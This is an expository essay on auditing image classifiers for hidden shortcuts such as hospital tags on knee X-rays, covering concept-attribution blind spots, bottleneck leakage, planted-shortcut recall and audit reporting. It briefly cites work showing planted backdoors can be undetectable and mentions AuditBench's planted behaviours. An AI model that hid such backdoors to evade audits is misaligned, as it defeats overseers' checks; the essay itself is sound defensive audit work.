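A model that passes every test on a list may still rely on a shortcut that is not on it, and the auditor cannot tell from the results whether it does. The AuditBench agents came across a fault that their benchmark had no entry for. An auditor can add an entry after a miss like this, and longer lists do catch more, but they have the same limit.

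### Directions that no test measures

TCAV takes the dot product of the gradient and a concept vector to measure how the output changes in the concept's direction. Take a layer with three neurons in which the gradient for "arthritis" is (2, 0, 3). The engineer tests "bone spur" and "narrow joint space", whose vectors lie along the first two axes, and gets sensitivities of 2 and 0. The squared length of the gradient is 2² + 0² + 3² = 13, and the tested directions account for 4/13 of it, or 31%. Neither test measures the largest component, which lies along the third axis, and that axis might represent the hospital tag.

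Both results would be the same if the third component were 0 or 300. A similar gap exists whenever a list has fewer independent directions than the layer has neurons, because at least one direction, w, is then at right angles to every tested vector v. Take a model whose output is h(a) for activations a, and add a dependence on w of any strength c:

h′(a) = h(a) + c × (w · a)

The new model's sensitivity to a listed concept is

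∇h′ · v = ∇h · v + c × (w · v) = ∇h · v

because w · v = 0. The two models get identical scores on every test, although the second may depend on w more than on all the listed concepts together. Better statistics cannot help, since the scores contain nothing that distinguishes the two.

Real layers are much larger. The last layer before the output in ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image. Each squared component of a random direction averages 1/2,048 of its squared length, so the space spanned by 50 linearly independent tested directions contains on average 50/2,048, or about 2.4%, of that squared length. Reaching an average of half would take 1,024 such directions.

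Earlier layers have even more dimensions, because TCAV counts every position in the image separately. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a layer of the image network VGG-16 with 7 × 7 positions and 512 numbers at each, or 25,088 dimensions. Fifty concepts cover 0.2% of them.

A list of 2,048 independent concepts would cover the whole of ResNet-50's last layer, but it still could not prove that no shortcut exists. The engineer would know the entire gradient, which a computer can calculate without any concepts. The tag's direction would be a mixture of the listed concepts, and no score would be labeled as the tag's.

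### Traces and curved concepts

The figure of 2.4% is too pessimistic for many shortcuts, because it is based on the assumption that they are unrelated to the listed concepts. For example, the bone-spur vector might be (0.8, 0, 0.6) instead of (1, 0, 0), so that it points partly toward the tag. The sensitivity would then rise from 2 to 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4, and the two tested directions would account for 11.56/13, or 89%, of the squared gradient. The tag would strongly affect the test results, but its effect would be labeled "bone spur".

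Nicolson and colleagues produced such a trace with artificial images of coloured shapes. They trained one network on images in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", the first network had high TCAV scores in several layers only for stripes and triangles. The second network also had high scores for red, but it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images correctly, so it probably did not use the colour.

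If "triangle" had been missing from the list, the score for red would have been a useful clue, which an auditor could have followed up by showing the network triangles of other colours. But auditors can't count on such clues, since Adebayo and colleagues found no significant trace of their planted tags in the scores of the ordinary hand concepts.

The geometry is too optimistic in another respect, because it gives every concept a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain why a network need not represent a concept this way. Their example uses four animals, which we can place at the corners of a square:

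| Animal | Stripes | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Yes | (1, 1) |
| Zebra | Yes | (−1, −1) |
| Lion | No | (1, −1) |
| Cow | No | (−1, 1) |

A straight line can separate each animal from the other three, which is enough for the network's task, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Each group's average activation is (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives no concept vector.

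Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a curved boundary around the concept's examples and report the share of a class's images that fall inside it. This would find the stripes, but the share measures how much the class and the concept overlap, so tigers would score highly whether or not the network used their stripes to recognize them. The method still needs someone to supply examples of the concept.

Even a shortcut on the list can escape if the model combines it with another. Yeh and colleagues warn that TCAV may miss concepts whose effects depend on one another, as in the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is present. Let a be 1 if a film has a tag and b be 1 if it has a dark border, and let the output for "arthritis" be

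h = a + b − 2ab

This equals 1 for films with only a tag or only a border and 0 for films with both or neither. The sensitivity to the tag is 1 − 2b, which is +1 without a border and −1 with one. If half of the films that the model classifies as arthritic have only a tag and half have only a border, the TCAV scores for the tag and the border are both 0.5, the same as for a meaningless concept. The model relies only on these two shortcuts, but the engineer's tests for them detect neither.

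### What 3,000 correct answers establish

An auditor could give up on concepts and simply count the model's errors on a large number of films. If a model fails at a rate p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

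After 3,000 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing research on the harms of treatments, recommends the same calculation for drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect. According to the guide, reviewers cannot conclude from zero events that the drug never causes the effect, and they should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. For the knee model, a failure can be counted only if someone knows the correct diagnosis.

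The cases must also be independent. If the 3,000 films came from 300 patients with ten nearly identical films each, the engineer would have only about 300 independent cases, and the bound would be closer to 1%.

The bound applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases. Suppose the hospital that supplied the 3,000 films never uses tags, but a second hospital tags 20% of its films, and 60% of the tagged films show healthy knees. If the model calls every tagged knee arthritic, it fails on at least 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% of the second hospital's films, which is 120 times the bound. Testing three million films from the first hospital would lower the bound to 0.0001%, but the model would still fail on at least 12% of the second hospital's films.

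Testing on films with tags doesn't reveal whether a model relies on the tags if they always accompany the disease. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) points out that models with shortcuts pass the usual validation tests when the misleading correlation is in both the training and the test data.

Only tagged films of healthy knees would expose the model. If one film in 10,000 is like this, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none. The engineer would need about 30,000 films for a 95% chance of including at least one.

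Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* for a user who receives a model trained by someone else. They put a three-pixel mark in the corner of 70% of the eights in a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on them. The user had only digits without the mark, and neither the network's accuracy nor its explanations on those digits revealed the flaw. When the researchers pasted the mark onto every test digit, the network lost about 30% of its accuracy.

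Coloured patches were a much rarer cue, appearing on only 1.5% of the harmless moles in a collection of skin photographs, but a classifier trained on the collection still became less accurate when the researchers pasted a patch onto every test image.

Anyone who had the right images could easily find these flaws. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately planted behaviours are computationally infeasible to detect.

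### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues proposed measuring whether a list of concepts is sufficient to explain a model's predictions. Their completeness score is

η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

A_model is the model's accuracy and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. A_concepts is the best accuracy the model can reach from only the concept scores, which measure how closely the activations for each part of an image align with each concept vector. To calculate it, the researchers train a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, which the rest of the original model uses to make its prediction.

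If guessing is right 50% of the time, the knee model 90% and the version restricted to concepts 86%, the completeness score is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.9.

A low score is a useful warning. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer is the exclusive or of several independent yes-or-no concepts, each present half of the time. The score is 1 when the list includes all of them, but leaving out just one reduces it to 0, because the remaining concepts provide no information about the answer.

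A high score is much less informative, because it averages over the available data. If 20 of 10,000 films have a tag, ignoring the tag can lower the accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, from 90% to 89.8%, and the completeness score would be at least 0.995. At a hospital where half of the films have tags, the same missing concept could determine most of the diagnoses.

A listed concept can also mask a common shortcut. If the tag and bone spurs appeared on exactly the same films in the data, and the model used only the tag, the bone-spur score would still be enough to reproduce every prediction, so the list would get a completeness score of 1. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, for one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the main term of the score equals the share of cases in which someone who knew only the concept could guess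 the prediction, whatever the reason for the match.

The original formula also compares the restricted model's answers with the correct labels instead of with the full model's answers. If the tag leads the full model to misdiagnose some healthy knees that the restricted model gets right, those films raise the completeness score of a concept list that omits the tag.

### Why a concept bottleneck leaks

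A concept bottleneck model has the concept list built in. One part of the network estimates the listed concepts from the image, and another part predicts the label from those estimates alone. Such a model for knees would first estimate bone spurs and joint space, then diagnose from those two numbers. Because "hospital tag" is not on the list, the tag should not be able to affect the diagnosis.

It does have a way, because the estimates are usually continuous numbers. The first part could output 0.91 for a bone spur on tagged films and 0.93 on untagged ones. Both mean "yes" to a person, but the second part can recover the tag from the difference. Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define its main form as

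I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's estimate and Y is the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the model's estimate of whether a bone spur is present leaks information if it reveals more about arthritis than the actual presence of a bone spur does.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a bottleneck model decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only its estimates of whether each digit was a four or a five. The data contained no fours or fives, so the true answer to both questions was always no. These concepts should have been useless, leaving accuracy at 50%, but it was 69%. Some digits look a little more like a four than others do, so the estimates varied with the digit's shape, and this variation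 helped the model predict the label. This happened even though the researchers had trained the concept part first, without reference to odd and even.

In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent conditions were true, but the bottleneck included only two of them. The true values of those two allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because it had learned during training to encode information about the third condition in its estimates of the other two.

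Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images through concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model's estimate of the grade encodes clues about the spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes those clues too, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

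Leakage is easy to overlook because it doesn't lower a model's accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels reveal nothing about the image or the answer, and then retraining the model. If the model still predicts well, the information must have leaked. An older design, whose final step uses continuous values, leaked strongly, while the new design showed no sign of it.

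A low leakage score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for four bottleneck designs. One scored almost zero because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so a tag could affect the diagnosis without passing through the concepts.

Rounding every concept estimate to 0 or 1 removes most of the ways it can carry extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had no connection to the label, and rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level expected by chance. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture more about the images than one would expect; twenty such concepts allow about a million combinations of answers.

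Rounding also does not control how the network arrives at a concept. If bone spurs are more common on tagged films, the part that estimates bone spurs may rely on the tag. The diagnosis will then depend on the same shortcut while appearing to depend on bone spurs. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe a related failure in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. Models can reach high accuracy with poor concepts even when researchers fix the step from concepts to labels in advance.

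Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so preventing leakage with a strict bottleneck discards information that the task needs. For example, a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognize reptiles. On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and a person can still improve its answers by correcting its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if the list is incomplete.

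This is a good argument for tolerating some leakage when accuracy matters most. It doesn't help an auditor, because a sign of disease missing from the concept set and a hospital tag can leak in the same way, and both raise accuracy on familiar data. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general.

### What an auditor can prove

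An auditor can prove much more about a change to the input if she can specify the change exactly. For example, a tag of 50 × 20 pixels fits into a film of 500 × 500 pixels in 451 × 481 = 216,931 positions. If she tries them all and the diagnosis never changes, she has proved that this tag has no effect on the diagnosis wherever it is placed on this film. The proof does not extend to other films or to a larger tag.

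A mathematical bound can sometimes replace the exhaustive search. If the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the image, an image change of size s changes the output by at most L × s. For example, if L = 4 and adding a tag changes the image by 0.05, the output changes by at most 0.2, so the tag cannot reverse a diagnosis whose score is more than 0.2 from the threshold. For deep networks, however, the smallest provable L is often too large for the bound to be useful.

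To test a whole population of films, the engineer has to go back to sampling, but she can now add the cue to every film she tests. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues works this way. If adding the tag changes none of 3,000 randomly chosen predictions, she can be 95% confident that it would change at most about 0.1% of predictions on similar films. A test on 3,000 untagged films could not support this claim.

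### Randomizing a suspected cue

A program can paste a tag, but it may not be able to imitate every difference between scanners. The hospital could instead assign patients to two scanners at random. Apart from chance differences, the two groups would then have the same mix of ages, diseases and all other factors, including those nobody has thought of. A difference between the model's average outputs for the two groups would be an effect of the scanner.

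If the model predicts arthritis for 41% of 1,000 patients on one scanner and 30% of 1,000 on the other, the difference is 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 15. The engineer would know that the scanner affects the predictions, but not whether the contrast, the border or the noise was responsible.

Random assignment is even more useful before training. If patients are assigned to scanners at random, the scanner does not predict the diagnosis, so using any of the scanner's traces, including invisible ones, does not help a network predict it either. Nobody has to list these traces, but someone must first suspect the scanner. Assigning scanners at random also does nothing about a cue such as a chest tube, which doctors insert because of the disease.

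Researchers cannot randomly assign a patient's sex or race, so they have to balance the data they have. Rane and colleagues did this with a model that distinguished binge drinkers from other people using brain scans. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, and ICON indicated that it relied mainly on sex. After they retrained it on a sample in which sex was unrelated to drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%.

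Two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing had disappeared. Some of the loss could come from training on fewer people. The remaining 3.3 points could reflect a real effect of drinking on the brain or another shortcut, because balancing, unlike random assignment, controls only for the variable the researchers chose.

### Reducing a dependence without finding it

Linhardt and colleagues tried to weaken hidden shortcuts without identifying them. Their method multiplies the activation of each neuron by

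m / (m + λ)

where m is the neuron's average squared activation on the user's clean images and λ sets how strict the method is. With λ = 1, a neuron that responds to horses and has m = 9 keeps 90% of its activation. A neuron that responds to a tag the user has never seen, with m = 0.01, keeps about 1%.

On the marked digits, this almost eliminated the difference in accuracy between images with and without the mark. On the skin photographs, a version that scales combinations of neurons raised accuracy on images with a patch by more than 10 percentage points, though the patch still had some effect. Retraining the whole network on clean skin photographs left accuracy on patched images virtually unchanged, so retraining on data without the cue does not necessarily remove a shortcut. For mountain bikes with a grey frame around the picture, no method helped.

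The user cannot measure the method's benefit without images that contain the cue, so they must guess how strict to be. The method also suppresses anything that the clean images seldom show, which in a hospital could include the signs of a rare disease. It does not suppress a shortcut that is common in the user's own images.

### Why a bounded claim is still useful

Finding a shortcut that nobody tested for would refute a claim that a model has no shortcuts, but a claim limited to the tested concepts could still hold. Rane and colleagues checked their brain-age model for dependence on eight suspected concepts. For six of them, they could compare the model's error on specially chosen test groups with its error on matched controls. The average error differed by no more than 0.07 years, which is small compared with the model's overall average error of 2.89 years.

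A more sensitive statistical test then found that the predictions did depend slightly on three of the eight concepts, including reaction time and how often people drank alcohol. It would therefore have been wrong to report that the model ignored these two concepts, but still correct to report that they changed its average error by only 0.01 and 0.03 years in the comparisons. A doctor could use those figures to decide whether the dependence matters.

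## How to run and report an audit for unknown shortcuts

An auditor who cannot rule out every shortcut can still search systematically, measure how often such a search succeeds, and report both the search and its success rate. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that hospitals and developers can follow. It counts a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it in a flawed way, because such a model is likely to fail later. By this definition, even when a patient has arthritis, the knee model makes an error if it bases the diagnosis on the tag.

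The procedure has five stages. The auditors define what the model is for and what harm it could do (scoping), list the ways it could fail (mapping), gather documents, data and the model (artifact collection), test the model, and decide what to do about the results (reflection).

For the mapping stage, Liu and colleagues borrow an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis, in which people list foreseeable failures and rank them. In their example, an audit of a program that detects hip fractures, the auditor scored each failure from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency. A failure that could injure or kill a patient scored 4 for severity, and one that happened several times a day scored 4 for frequency. The ranking helps auditors decide what to test first, but Liu and colleagues warn that auditors cannot be certain they have foreseen all the risks.

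The testing stage includes exploratory error analysis, which needs no predefined list. An auditor goes through the model's false positives and false negatives and looks for what they have in common. In the hip audit, many of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints, for example in patients with Paget's disease. The auditor then labelled all such hips in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall.

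Error analysis works less well when a shortcut usually gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a model that detects collapsed lungs, whose AUC was 0.94 on X-rays with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. An auditor who reviewed the cases this model missed would see mostly X-rays without drains, and it is hard to notice that a drain is absent. Comparing the errors with correctly classified X-rays makes the drain easier to spot.

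### What the FDA asks for

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit to market an AI-enabled device. It describes AI bias as a tendency to produce incorrect results in a "systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable" way. One of its examples is a collection of skin photographs in which every melanoma has a ruler beside it. The FDA notes that such a cue is particularly hard to identify if the test data contain it too.

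The draft recommends reducing this risk mainly through how manufacturers choose and describe their data. They should report the clinical sites, dates, equipment and processing methods. Test data should generally come from sites that supplied no training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should also report performance separately by site, equipment (such as camera brand), age, sex and race.

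These measures would have exposed many of the COVID-19 classifiers that failed at other hospitals. They would be less likely to expose a classifier's reliance on chest drains, which are common at every site, unless someone thought to define a subgroup by whether patients had a drain.

The recommendations are not binding, and the draft is not yet final. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has made finalizing the draft a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, along with drafting advice on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) had asked for comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

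### An order of work

An audit for unknown shortcuts can combine these recommendations with the search methods from the earlier cases. Each step needs different access:

| Step | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Study how people collected the data | Records of sites, dates, machines and processing, and the staff who know them |
| Search without a list | Images and the model's outputs; for attribution maps or sparse autoencoders, also its internals |
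| Write named hypotheses | Examples of each pattern and a specialist who can interpret them |
| Test by intervention | Images that played no part in the search, and a way to run the model on altered copies |
| Watch after release | Current inputs and outputs, and later diagnoses where they exist |

The first step doesn't require the model. The engineer with the knee X-rays would list every difference in where, when and how staff took the arthritic and healthy patients' films. She can also search the images themselves. Liu and colleagues show brain scans from four sources along the two directions in which the scans vary most. Before standardization, the scans differed most by source, so an engineer could see before training a model on them that it could easily learn to recognize the source.

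Liu and colleagues consider access to the complete training data a low priority, because a model's errors on training data are a poor guide to its errors in use. They also think running the model on new cases gives an auditor most of the benefit of seeing its code and parameters. AuditBench gives the second view some support, since in its tests sending many varied prompts usually worked better than reading a model's internals.

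The first view is harder to accept for shortcuts, because they are correlations in the training data. A data sheet describing the collection can partly substitute for the data, but it contains only what somebody thought to record. It might omit, for example, that one department's archive stored its films with black and white reversed.

For the second step, the engineer should use several methods, such as clustered attribution maps and a sparse autoencoder, because they miss different shortcuts. She should also record how long she searched and how many images and features she examined, because finding nothing in two months is much stronger evidence that there are no unknown shortcuts than finding nothing in an afternoon.

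Next, she turns each pattern into a statement that could be false, such as "adding the hospital tag to an untagged film raises the arthritis score". Before she opens the fresh data, she writes down how large an effect must be to matter. An expert panel can help with the wording, but as the blood-sugar example showed, experts can find a plausible explanation for an effect in either direction. If nobody can name a pattern, she can still group its examples under a number and test whether removing the pattern changes the output.

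The intervention needs a control, because any edit might change the model's output. If pasting the tag onto 500 untagged films changes 30% of the diagnoses but pasting a blank patch of the same size changes only 2%, the tag affects the model's output. If both change 30%, the model may be reacting to any pasted patch.

Testing more hypotheses raises the chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Dividing the threshold by 12, to about 0.004, brings this chance below 5%.

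### Watching the model after release

Changes at a hospital that no auditor planned can separate a shortcut from the disease for the first time. If the second hospital stops tagging its films, the knee model may suddenly miss arthritis that it used to detect.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) also says that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The agency asked developers and hospitals which tools they use to monitor devices and what triggers a closer evaluation, but the request set no requirements. Under the January draft, manufacturers generally don't have to submit a monitoring plan for a device they seek to clear as substantially equivalent to an existing one, though the FDA can make one a condition of approval for devices in its premarket approval process.

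Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals often don't record the correct diagnosis for each case, so auditors may have to rely on incident reports and comments from users. The engineer can also watch the model's outputs, which need no diagnoses. Suppose the model normally calls 30% of 400 films a week arthritic. Chance alone gives this figure a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400) = 0.023

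If the figure rises to 41% in the week a new scanner arrives, the rise is almost five standard errors, which is enough reason to investigate the scanner. A stable figure does not rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut could add as many false positives as false negatives. Breaking the figure down by scanner and department would reveal some of these cases.

Liu and colleagues also recommend agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance, below which the hospital immediately stops using the model. This avoids an argument about the threshold after something has gone wrong.

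### Planting shortcuts to measure recall

An audit's recall is the share of the shortcuts present that it finds. To estimate it, a second group can plant shortcuts without telling the audit team what they are. Software engineers have long used this idea. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace it to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting defects in programs before testing them.

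For the knee model, the planting group would need the training data and the means to retrain the model. It could make 20 copies with one planted shortcut each and add 10 copies with none, so that false alarms also count. It should use the spurious score to check that each of the 20 learned its shortcut, and keep some that rely on it only moderately, which Adebayo and colleagues left out. The audit team should not know the kinds of shortcut or how many copies are clean. Both groups should agree beforehand on what counts as a find and how many guesses the team may submit for each copy.

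Suppose the team finds 14 of the 20. The estimated recall is 14/20 = 70%. A simple way to get a 95% interval is to add two imaginary finds and two imaginary misses, which gives 16 out of 24, or 0.667, and then calculate

0.667 ± 1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333 / 24) = 0.667 ± 0.189

The interval runs from roughly 48% to 86%. If the team had found 70 of 100, it would run from about 60% to 78%, but few developers will retrain a large model a hundred times.

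The interval reflects only the uncertainty from a small sample. It applies to shortcuts like the planted ones, and the overall recall depends on the mix of kinds planted. Suppose the team found 11 of 12 visible marks (92%) but only 3 of 8 changes in contrast (38%). With 4 marks and 16 contrast changes, the same team would have found about half of the shortcuts at the same rates, instead of 70%. Reporting recall separately for each kind avoids this problem but widens the intervals.

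Like the planted behaviours in AuditBench, planted shortcuts may be easier to find than natural ones. Briand and colleagues cite Musa and others, who made this objection to planted software defects because natural defects are hard to imitate. One partial remedy is to copy shortcuts that other auditors found by accident in real models, such as padding at the edges of an image or a reversed brightness scale.

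Even so, a recall figure makes a clean result easier to interpret. If the model has one natural shortcut and the team's recall for that kind is 70%, the team has a 30% chance of missing it. If the model has three such shortcuts and the team's chances of finding them are independent, the team has about a 66% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.7³).

### Estimates from overlapping teams

Two teams that search the same model independently can estimate how much remains without planting anything. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For two audit teams, the formula is

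N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of shortcuts the teams found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. If one team confirms 10 shortcuts, the other confirms 8, and they have 5 in common, N is 10 × 8 / 5 = 16. The second team found half of the first team's shortcuts, so its own 8 are probably about half of the total. Together the teams found 13, so an estimated 3 remain unfound.

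The formula assumes that every shortcut is equally easy to find. Suppose a model has 10 conspicuous shortcuts and 20 faint ones, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any given conspicuous one and a 10% chance of finding any given faint one. Each team will find about 10, and they will have about 6.6 in common. The formula then gives 10 × 10 / 6.6, or about 15, when the true total is 30. Together, the teams would miss nearly 17 shortcuts but estimate that they had missed about 2.

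A shortcut that neither team can see has no effect on the estimate. Teams that use agents based on the same language model, or that look only at pictures, probably share many such blind spots. Using different methods helps, but teams that specialize too much can make the estimate too high. For example, if one looks only for visible marks and the other only for scanner traces, they will find few of the same shortcuts. If they find none in common, the formula gives no estimate.

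The estimates have mostly been too low. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on NASA professionals' inspections of eight requirements documents with known defects. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the versions that account for some defects being harder to find than others were typically off by 5 to 16%. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates and attribute them to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet.

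A hospital will seldom pay for four independent audits. With two teams, a high estimate is useful because it shows that the search should continue, but a low estimate is a poor reason to stop searching.

### Wording the result

Liu and colleagues recommend a summary report that includes the ranked risks, data, test results, plans for reducing risk and final decisions. In its draft, the FDA asks that a device's labelling include its known limitations. The report of an audit for unknown shortcuts should also list what the auditors did not search, because a reader may otherwise assume the audit covered it.

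"The audit found no shortcuts" is therefore a poor summary, even if it is true. For the knee model, a better one might read:

> Two auditors spent 15 days examining version 3 of the model on 6,000 adult knee films from two hospitals. They reviewed the collection records, all the errors, clustered attribution maps and the 200 sparse-autoencoder features with the largest effects. They tested 12 hypotheses on 3,000 new films and confirmed one: adding a hospital tag changed 4% of diagnoses. Two patterns remain unexplained. In a blind trial, the same auditors found 11 of 12 planted marks and 3 of 8 planted contrast changes, and raised false alarms on 2 of 10 clean models. They did not examine films from portable machines, films of children, or combinations of cues.

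A hospital that uses portable machines would know from the last sentence that it needs its own test. Because recall for contrast changes was low, a hospital with a different scanner would also have reason to compare the model's results on both machines before relying on it. The summary describes only version 3, even if the developer later retrains the model.
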